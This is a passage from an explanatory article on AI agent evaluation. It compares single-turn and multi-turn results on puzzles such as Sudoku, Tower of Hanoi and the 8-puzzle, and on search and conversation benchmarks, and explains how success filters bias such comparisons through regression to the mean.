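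The count of correct digits is more informative about Qwen3-30B-A3B. In multi-step mode it averaged 1.3 correct digits per four-by-four puzzle. If the one grid it solved started empty, that grid accounts for 16 digits, and the other fourteen runs had only three or four in total. The model therefore failed almost at once, before small errors could accumulate over many turns. It may have committed to digits without first working out the grid, which single-shot mode would have forced it to do, or the software may have rejected its moves. In one six-by-six run in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, the game stopped with no correct digits and the label "action_execution_error", which could cover either kind of failure.

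The same pattern holds on larger, nine-by-nine grids, where Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 1.8 correct digits on average and solved no puzzles in either mode. Seely and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to find the break-in. In a puzzle called Ascension, a human expert found it after about four and a half minutes and finished in about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but resorted to trial and error. Runs that end after about two digits can't measure how well a model handles a long game.

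Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, also describes models that place digits through steps that look consistent until a contradiction appears near the end. Multi-step mode does not reveal this failure because it ends the run at the first wrong digit, long before the contradiction would appear.

Newer models solve more of the large grids. In May 2025 the best result on the nine-by-nine puzzles was two of 70, by o3-mini-high in single-shot mode. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5 High led with 18 of the 70 (25.7%). This suggests that models have got better at finding break-ins, but a single score cannot show whether the gap between the two modes has changed.

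*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) makes a larger comparison, which could settle more than fifteen small puzzles can. It tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, both in one response and over many turns. In the multi-turn version, the agent can check its work against the puzzle's rules as it goes, so any advantage over the single-response version would combine the effects of extra turns and of learning about mistakes.

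### Hundreds of moves in one response

A task can still be long when the model answers it in one turn. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) asked reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, to write out every move of a Tower of Hanoi solution in a single response. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, a puzzle that takes 31 moves. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight disks, and every model eventually fell to almost zero. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to produce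 shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens to spare. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit on reasoning itself. They also found that supplying the solution method did not help.

Compounding errors alone can produce something that looks like a collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, its step accuracy would have been about 0.993. The same accuracy gives these results at other sizes:

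| Disks | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the success rate falls sharply even though no single move becomes harder. At nine disks, a model with this accuracy would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time.

Constant accuracy per move doesn't explain all the results. In an appendix responding to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first error around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require. If half the attempts failed by then, accuracy per move would be about 98.3%, and a model that accurate would finish only 58% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished nearly all of them. It also failed before move 50 with twelve disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The model was apparently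 less accurate from early on in larger puzzles, perhaps because it had seen short solutions more often in training.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the collapse came from randomness in choosing tokens over a long answer. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and it still collapsed, one disk sooner than before. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but errors could still be compounding, because the most probable token can be wrong at some positions and longer solutions contain more such positions.

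### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment tested both how well a model could reason and how much it would write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for thirteen disks would not fit within the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Models also cut long answers short. One stopped partway through and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

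When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm success rate, but the test shows that these models could produce a method that works for any number of disks.

The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that models fail well before the limit, and suggests that they stop too soon because of incorrect estimates of how much they can write. Stopping too soon would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found errors early in the solutions. The program isn't decisive evidence either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model can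 reproduce the code from memory without being able to follow it for 255 moves. The two sets of results are compatible if the models could produce the method but could not carry it out reliably in a long answer.

The dispute over River Crossing, another of Apple's four puzzles, concerns reasoning more directly. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can never cross in a boat that holds three, yet the benchmark counted models as failing these impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version, along with towers of more than twelve disks, and replied that models were already mostly failing at three pairs, which need only eleven crossings. This is the best evidence on Apple's side, because neither a token limit nor accumulated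 small errors plausibly expl
 failure on so short a puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for two and three pairs, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early collapse. With a four-person boat, it reliably moved 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

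In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so every actor is always beside their own agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings without further reasoning. The five-pair puzzle has a far shorter solution but requires much more reasoning, because two pairs don't fit in its boat for three and the solver has to split pairs up and plan who waits on each bank.

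### Playing the Tower of Hanoi through an environment

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for a fixed number of moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This rules out the length of any one response as the main cause of failure, but an eight-disk puzzle still takes at least 255 correct moves in total, so errors could accumulate across responses.

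Splitting the puzzle into turns may also have made a useful pattern harder to follow. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each turn in between has only one legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. A model writing the whole solution can continue this pattern, but one that sees only the current pegs has to work out where in the pattern it is. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

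In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) let models make one move at a time. The environment blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one, and the model received the full history of its moves. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the solution in one response.

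This result strongly supports the view that the failures come from reasoning. The models no longer had to keep track of the pegs, and one bad move did not end the game, yet they went in loops. At eight disks, when they returned to a position they had already visited, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. As the number of disks grew, their choices moved further from both the best moves and random ones, which suggests they were following fixed patterns rather than searching for the solution.

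The evidence is limited, however. Su and colleagues ran each test once, on a single puzzle, with no more than eight disks. They tested only the ordinary versions of the two models in the environment. The reasoning versions did better when answering in one response, and might have detected that they were looping. The growing history could also have contributed to the result, since it made the input longer and filled it with examples of the model's own mistakes.

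### Planning the same route twenty times

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) found an even larger gap in the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves to solve. GPT-5-Thinking, the best of the four models tested, solved 30% of 50 puzzles in one response when the prompt included three worked examples of a simple search, and 8% without them.

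The researchers then let the model continue from its last valid position for up to three more attempts. They told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed, and its success rate rose to 68%. Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their best score, 18%, when they continued from their last valid position with no explanation. Keeping earlier progress apparently helped these two models more than advice did.

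In the move-by-move version, the model received the current board, a list of valid moves and its own previous move, and chose one move per turn. None of the four models solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking ended every run by returning to a board it had already visited. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

The rules of this version make that conclusion less certain. A repeated board ended the run, but the model had no record of the boards it had visited. It did have its last move, which was enough to avoid undoing it, and some of the loops may have been simple reversals. But the shortest other loop in the 8-puzzle takes twelve moves, and the model could not detect one from its last move alone.

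The model also had to plan afresh every turn. To answer in one response, it needs to find a twenty-move route only once. If its plan is not carried over between moves, it must choose well twenty times, and two reasonable plans may lead in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini's results are clearer evidence of weak planning because it often avoided loops. It used all 50 moves in 68% of its runs, yet its average of about 47 valid moves brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places. A fairer comparison with the one-response version would let the model keep its plan, or at least show it the boards it had visited.

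### Losing track inside a single response

The opposite problem arises when a model must track many changes without an environment to show them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this with puzzles where the model must put a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items. Each decision is simple, since swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list closer to the goal. The model writes all the swaps in one response, and a program checks whether they produce the right list.

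GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed thirty, and fewer than 10% beyond fifty. With constant step accuracy, 78% at ten swaps would imply 47% at thirty and 29% at fifty. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that the error rate rises as the model works. Their fitted formula for GPT-4o is

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d,

where ε(d) is the probability of an error at step d. It rises from about 2% at the first step to 5% at the thirtieth, and the chance of a flawless run falls to half at about 22 steps. Across twelve models, success crossed 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps.

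However, list length also changed with puzzle length. The lists had 8, 12 or 16 items, and a list of eight never needs more than 28 swaps, so every puzzle that needed more used a longer list. Longer lists are harder to keep track of at every step, which may account for some of the apparent rise in the error rate.

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the reasoning gets longer, attention spreads more thinly and the model tracks the current list less accurately. Encouraging models to reason for longer added at most about one percentage point, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length added 0.9 points. On puzzles that needed more than twenty swaps, models succeeded 76% to 94% of the time when they could call an exact solver, compared with 17% to 42% without it.

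These results show that the models tested had difficulty keeping exact track of a long sequence, but they don't show that attention sets a fixed limit. One small model and 5,000 examples can't establish what training could achieve, and the researchers ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models could probably have done better. The solver both found the route and kept track of the list, so its advantage can't be attributed to tracking alone. In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues say they would change their view if a model without tools matched the solver's results on puzzles beyond the 50% point.

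A single-turn test can therefore make a long, easy puzzle look too hard for a model. The model may be able to choose each move correctly but lose track of the current position partway through its answer. An environment that displayed the position after each move would have prevented this mistake. Passing the test is better evidence that a model can solve the puzzle than failing is that it can't, but a model that passes may still lose track of its plan when it has to play one move at a time.

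### Newer models

Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies, so the puzzle sizes at which they collapsed describe older models. ARC Prize gives up to three scores for each recent model. These appear to cover ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of grid puzzles that models answer directly, and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6, from September 2026, scored 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.95%. Evidently, a large number of turns does not in itself prevent the strongest models from succeeding.

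DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the same month, scored 94.5%, 72.9% and 3.26%. A model can evidently be good at puzzles it answers directly and fail almost completely at interactive ones. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also require an agent to discover the rules by playing, so the model's low score on them may reflect poor exploration rather than the number of turns.

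## What does a single-turn test miss when the agent must find information?

A Sudoku grid shows the player everything needed to solve it. In ARC-AGI-3 games, the rules are hidden, and much of the work that people give to agents also requires finding missing information, such as the cause of a software bug or the price of a flight. The agent has to decide where to look, whether what it found is relevant, and when it knows enough to stop. It can get these decisions wrong even if the task takes few turns and needs only simple deductions. Information gathering is therefore a third possible cause of failure, besides reasoning difficulty and length. A single-turn proxy can't detect this kind of failure because its prompt includes all the information the model needs.

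### School arithmetic with the facts hidden

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds search tasks from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school arithmetic problems. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model splits this into the question and two premises, then rewrites each premise as a realistic document, such as a chat in which Natalia tells her father about April's sales. All the documents go into one database. The model being tested gets the question with its documents in the single-turn version, but only the question in the agent version, where it has to search the database.

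Many of the problems share a name like Alice, so putting thousands of them in one database creates confusion that the originals did not have. The researchers gave problems with the same name different dates, and invented names for characters such as "a farmer". They also removed the name from the text of 30% of the documents, leaving it in an attached label, so that an agent could not simply search for "Natalia". They kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved when it had all the right documents, which left 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents, or about 4.4 per problem.

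A search returns the five documents closest in meaning to the query, and a second command fetches the next five. Each model attempted 100 sampled problems, usually with three random seeds, and could make up to 50 searches per problem.

| Model | Searches per problem | Found every relevant document | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.3 | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0 | 52% | 67% |
| Grok-4 | 7.2 | 42% | 53% |
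| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 25% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.4 | 24% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.9 | 8% | 19% |

DeepSeek-V3 typically stopped too soon, searching once and then answering. The documents for a problem usually cover about three different topics, so one query seldom finds them all. The model's runs were far too short for small errors to accumulate over many turns.

In a run of the opposite kind, o3 had to work out how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, and the answer depended on six documents about two purchases of apples. On its fifth search, o3 found a record of Becky's discount. It then searched for lunch payments, membership dues and a phone bill, among other things, but found nothing more until its 31st search, for a coupon, turned up Kelly's order slip. Four searches later it had all six documents. The arithmetic was easy, but the search was hard because nothing at the start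 indicated that the question was about apples.

### How large is the drop?

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 loses about 33 percentage points compared with the single-turn version, and that DeepSeek-V3 loses up to 80. These figures match the difference between 100% and each model's score when it must search. But the 100% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's single-turn score, which is perfect because the researchers removed the problems it failed. They give no single-turn scores for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. Both would probably do well on school arithmetic, but if a model scored 95% with all the documents provided, five points of its reported loss would not come from having to search.

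Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems. Some of these may just be hard to search for. Others may have faults that the filter could not have caught, because Claude saw only the right documents. A question that is clear beside its own four documents may be ambiguous in a database of 32,000, where another person's receipt also seems to fit. If all of these problems were unsolvable, the best possible score would be 88%, and GPT-5 would be 21 points below that rather than 33 points below 100%.

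The scores may also overstate how well models find information. GPT-5 found every relevant document for only 52% of problems but answered 67% correctly, so at least 15% of its runs succeeded on incomplete evidence. Some documents probably state things a model already knows, because the instructions for splitting the problems said to write out implicit knowledge as explicit premises. GPT-5 may also have remembered some answers, because GSM8K has been public since 2021.

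Part of the loss also comes from the search engine, which belongs to the harness. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the software that matches queries to documents with a smaller model, o3's score fell from 68% to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 23%, though they call the search engine's effect marginal.

The best evidence that finding information is a separate difficulty comes from changing the size of the database. With a sixteenth of the documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 38% to 62%, Grok-4's from 53% to 69% and o3's from 68% to 80%. All eight models tested this way improved. The arithmetic was no easier, and the runs were only a little shorter (o3 made about 11 searches instead of 13). The smaller database also holds fewer problems, so the sampled problems probably differed and the gains are approximate. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain why all eight models improved.

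### Does it help to return to an earlier search?

To study how the agents searched, Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and matched each query to the nearest group. A search counts as exploration if it enters a new group, exploitation if it stays in the previous search's group, and a revisit if it returns to a group the agent had left. Models with a higher share of revisits tended to be more accurate. Revisits made up 25% of o3's searches and none of DeepSeek-V3's.

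Part of this correlation is automatic, because a revisit takes at least three searches: one to enter a group, one to leave it and one to come back. The researchers also prompted Kimi-K2 to continue whenever it tried to stop, which raised its average from 5 searches to 25 and its share of revisits from 12% to 32%. The share of problems for which it found every relevant document rose from 24% to 44%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%.

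That result is evidence that revisiting is not the missing skill, and it shows that finding the documents is not enough. Twenty more searches leave many irrelevant documents in the model's context, and the repeated prompts may have led it to abandon correct answers. A tool that encouraged revisits raised Kimi-K2's accuracy to 46%, but so did a tool that only made it write down its thoughts, without increasing the share of revisits. Returning to earlier searches therefore seems more likely to accompany persistence than to explain why persistent agents succeed.

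### Releasing an instruction in pieces

GSM-Agent changes the single-turn test in two ways, by spreading the facts over several turns and by making the agent retrieve them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) makes only the first change. It splits complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. The model has to wait for the facts, or ask for them, and put them together.

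In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Jay gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the last message, about melting, will calculate three hours.

Each instruction appeared in three forms: the original wording in one turn, the pieces as a bulleted list in one turn, and the pieces spread over several turns. The bulleted list is the control that matters most here. If cutting up the instruction had lost information or made the wording awkward, scores would fall on the list as well. Across 15 models and 600 instructions, with ten runs of each, the list kept 95% of the original performance on average, and the conversation kept 61%. GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, did as follows on the tasks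 with a right or wrong answer:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one turn | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| School arithmetic | 91.7% | 89.7% | 70.7% |

The conversations even had an advantage, because they ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so it could make several attempts.

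Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to separate a model's ability from its reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Moving from one turn to several lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In its better runs, a model usually still solved the task, as one would expect if it was capable of the reasoning. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others.

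The drop seems to come from models starting to answer before the instruction is complete, rather than from the length of the conversation. Models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and then kept it when new facts arrived. In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two pieces were enough to cause the drop, and further cuts made little difference. If each turn carried its own risk of error, eight turns should have done much more damage than two.

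Repeating the facts recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the bulleted list, 59.1% in conversation, and 76.6% when the user ended the conversation by restating every piece of the instruction. The remaining gap of about 14 points presumably arose because the earlier conversation was still in the model's context.

### Is the model at fault, and do newer models do better?

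The models in this experiment did not know that more information would follow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. A model that answers an incomplete request with a sensible guess may be doing what many users want. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) offer some support for this view in *Found in Conversation*. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, without a stronger model to learn from, to behave in conversation as they already did when given everything at once. The models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance, so at least small models can learn to close most of the gap without first becoming better at the tasks.

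In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores were lower in the conversation by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. Newer models still do worse in conversation, though Luna's drop was smaller than GPT-4o's. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the original ones, since GPT-4o's gap was about 28 points in the 2025 study. The retest also left out the bulleted list, so some of each gap may come from the rewording.

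It did test whether a model's earlier replies mislead it. The researchers replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average gap, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores on calls to software tools rose by 22 points, while scores on Python functions fell by 13, probably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. Clearing an agent's history therefore doesn't help on every task.

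### Changing course after new evidence

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) object in *State Design Matters* that single-turn tests separate reasoning from interaction, and so cannot show whether a model revises its beliefs and decisions as its actions change the environment. Within a single response, a model has all the evidence from the start and corrects only its own deductions. An agent may act on a belief for ten turns before a web page contradicts it. The agent then has to notice the conflict and abandon work it has already done.

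An agent can notice that a result is wrong and still submit it. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that had to find a software project created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the project did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

Shen and colleagues mainly argue that agents benefit from more interaction. When the agent declared a task finished, they told it to think again and let it continue acting. On 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, this raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, from about 23% to at least 28%. Using the same computation for longer reasoning before each action, or for a vote among several proposed actions, gained less than 3%. They explain that interaction gives the agent new information, whereas further thought only rearranges what it already has.

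Five percentage points is about three tasks out of 62, so this is modest evidence. Not every success depended on new information, either. In one case, the agent realised that it had only displayed an address it was supposed to change, a mistake it could have noticed before stopping.

On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on real websites, the untrained model succeeded 55.8% of the time. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, but training with a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent explored aimlessly. Raising the limit gradually from 10 to 30 gave 64.8%. In one task, an agent trained this way had to find the baking temperature for a well-reviewed apple pie. A pop-up blocked the first recipe and the second gave no temperature, so the agent went back to the list and found a third. Earlier in training, it would keep retrying the first recipe.

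When information is hidden, an extra turn can make success possible as well as giving the agent another chance to fail. If a designer cuts the number of turns in such a task and the score falls, that may be because the agent saw less information.

### Can exploration be measured directly?

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 models move around grid maps that revealed a square's contents only when the agent stepped on it. Some squares held tasks that the agent could complete only after completing others. The tasks had meaningless labels, so general knowledge did not help.

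The researchers count a move as an error if no reasonable strategy would produce it, for example if it leads away from every useful square or keeps looping through known squares. It is an exploration error if the agent needed to find new squares, and an exploitation error if the agent had already found where it needed to go. If either exploring or exploiting would have been reasonable, the error counts as both types.

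Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often. The exploration error rate, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 95% of the variation in success between models, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. This relationship is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every map, so by April 2026 the best models could handle this kind of exploration.

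Much of the weaker models' difficulty was in keeping track of information. When the harness supplied a written record of the map and the tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 63% to 93% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. It had apparently been wandering because it lost track of where it had been. By contrast, *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings failed mostly because they had never looked, and only secondarily because they could not recall what they had seen. Both findings can be true, since an agent on a grid map needs its record to choose the next square, while an agent that hurries through an assigned task has little reason to look around.

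Agents also misjudge when to stop looking. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the highest point of an unknown landscape and often used most of their budget around the first peak they found. Simple scripted strategies beat them. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three used most of their measurements to re-test candidates, while one relied too readily on single readings. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, so part of the problem was coming up with new candidates.

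*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exploring from acting by giving them to different models. Each model under test explores an environment for up to 100 steps without a task, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then carries out the tasks. Differences in the final score must therefore come from the exploration. Poor exploration sometimes made Qwen3-4B do worse.

### When is a single-turn proxy a fair control?

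For fully visible puzzles with known rules, such as Sudoku, a single-turn proxy is a reasonable control for reasoning difficulty, because the environment's replies contain only what the agent could have worked out for itself.

When the agent must find facts in its environment, a single-turn test that supplies those facts can still show whether the model can solve the problem with them. In GSM-Agent, this rules out arithmetic as the main obstacle. But the gap between the single-turn and agent versions reflects searching, stopping, handling irrelevant documents and working over many turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction length.

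In some tasks, the proxy also gives away the answer to the hardest part. A model given the six documents about Kelly and Becky can see that the question is about apples, which o3 needed more than thirty searches to discover. Likewise, when a programmer receives only the ten lines of code that contain a bug, most of the debugging has already been done. If a benchmark is meant to measure research or diagnosis, choosing what to read is part of the reasoning, and a version that supplies the right material doesn't test that ability.

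Intermediate versions of the test can narrow down the cause of a failure. A designer could deliver the right documents one per turn, without any searching, to measure how spreading them out affects performance. Another version could give the same model, in a fresh prompt, the documents the agent had found by the time it stopped. If the model now answered correctly, the search had succeeded and something in the long interaction had caused the wrong answer. If it still failed and an essential document was missing, the agent had stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place.

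## What happens when a benchmark keeps only the tasks a model can solve?

A success filter keeps only tasks that a chosen model has already solved. Kim and colleagues applied one to Sudoku puzzles, and Zhu and colleagues applied one to arithmetic problems. If the model later fails one of these tasks over many turns, a lack of reasoning ability seems unlikely to be the cause.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. The relevant measure is the task's true solve rate, the share of tries that would succeed over a very large number of tries. A filter based on one or a few tries gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

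### One success is partly luck

Suppose half the tasks in a pool have a true solve rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The model tries each task once, and the designer keeps the ones the model solves. The model solves 90% of the easier tasks and 30% of the harder ones, so the easier tasks make up three quarters of the kept set. The average true solve rate of that set is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

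Keeping only the tasks a model solved in a single turn can make interaction length look more harmful than it is. The model scored 100% on these tasks during filtering because the designer dropped every task it failed. Suppose it would score about 75% on a second single-turn attempt, and it also scores 75% on the same tasks over many turns. Comparing the multi-turn score with the original 100% would wrongly attribute a 25-percentage-point drop to length.

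This is regression to the mean. When people select items by a noisy measurement, the selected items tend to score closer to the average the next time, because the luck that helped some of them through does not repeat. If p is a task's true solve rate and the filter requires one success in one try, the expected score on a second try is

E[p²] / E[p] = mean + variance / mean,

with the mean and variance of p taken over the whole pool before filtering. Here that is 0.6 + 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.75. The filter raises the average only to the extent that tasks differ. If every task had a true rate of 0.6, the filter would discard 40% of them and the rest would still have a rate of 0.6.

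Other rules give different results on the same pool:

| Rule for keeping a task | Share of tasks kept | True solve rate of the kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 60% |
| At least one success in four tries | 88% | 64% |
| One success in one try | 60% | 75% |
| Two successes in two tries | 45% | 84% |
| Four successes in four tries | 33% | 89% |

Requiring four successes removes most of the error but also two thirds of the tasks. Even then, a model that performed just as well over many turns would appear to drop by 11 points. No filter could raise the average success rate above 0.9 in this pool, since no task has a higher rate.

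Real models behave similarly. *Attention as a Compass* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, looked at problems for which every answer in a first round of sampling was correct. Only about 70–80% of them were also answered without error in the second round.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, shows the same effect with the opposite filter. It excluded questions that leading models could answer, yet models released before the benchmark still scored above zero on the final set, including 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. The paper attributes this to randomness in the models' answers.

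Leaderboards have this problem too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among models with the same average performance, those ranked near the top tend to have inflated scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently biased upward when researchers tuned a system on a benchmark and then reported the best-scoring version's result on the same data.

### Solving the kept tasks again

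The designer can fix this by running the model on the kept tasks again in one turn, with fresh samples, and using only the new results as the single-turn score. In the example, the new score would be about 75%, the same as the multi-turn score, so the apparent drop from longer interaction would disappear. The new score has to include the tasks that the model fails this time, because dropping them would filter the tasks again.

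Comparing each task with itself also makes the estimate more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. With 100 kept tasks from the example and one fresh try in each format, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. Four tries in each format reduce it to about 5. A study with few tasks and single runs could therefore miss a real drop of several points even after a proper retest.

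*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from multi-turn failures and retried them in a single turn. Its benchmark has 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reveals or changes requirements during a conversation. In one, the user starts with a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock and gradually adds barcode scanning, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a timeline to build everything within a couple of months, a request the model should reject.

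The researchers selected scenarios that a model had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into one prompt. The model then consistently passed a substantial share of them. As a control, they did the same with scenarios that the model had consistently passed, and it still passed most of them.

Requiring consistent results in both formats guards against luck. If "consistent" meant three identical results in a row, a scenario with a 30% pass rate in both formats would qualify as a failure about a third of the time, but would then count as a recovery only about 3% of the time. In the control, combining the messages rarely made the model fail a scenario it could handle. Rerunning the failed scenarios as conversations would check for luck more directly, by showing how many the model passed without any change of format.

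### Unusually easy long tasks

Retesting corrects the comparison between formats on the tasks that remain, but the filter may remove different kinds of task at different lengths. Suppose that half the puzzles at each length are plain and half are tricky, with these success rates:

| Puzzle | Passes the single-turn filter | Solved turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 90% | 90% |
| Short and tricky | 80% | 60% |
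| Long and plain | 90% | 80% |
| Long and tricky | 10% | 50% |

The agent scores ten points lower on long puzzles than on short ones, for both plain and tricky puzzles. Without a filter, its multi-turn score would fall from 75% to 65%. The filter keeps most of the short tricky puzzles but few of the long tricky ones, so plain puzzles make up 53% of the short set and 90% of the long set. On the filtered sets, the agent scores 76% on short puzzles and 77% on long ones, which completely hides the effect of length.

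A designer can detect this by reporting the share of tasks that passed at each length. If the shares differ greatly, the short and long sets probably differ in more than length. Matching short and long tasks on their fresh single-turn solve rates would reduce the imbalance but not remove it in this example, because the format affects plain and tricky puzzles differently.

The discarded tasks also matter if the designer wants to draw a conclusion about all tasks. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula for comparing two models when a benchmark omits part of its population, and the same arithmetic works for one model in two formats. If the filter removes a share W of the tasks, then

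difference on all tasks = (1 − W) × difference on kept tasks + W × difference on discarded tasks.

Suppose the filter discards 40% of the tasks, and a retest shows that playing over many turns lowers the agent's score on the rest by ten points. If the agent scored 15 points higher over many turns on the discarded tasks, the overall effect would be zero. That could happen if the model failed them when answering in a single response because it lost track of the position, which the environment displays in the multi-turn version. The designer can check by running the discarded tasks in both formats.

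### At least once or every time

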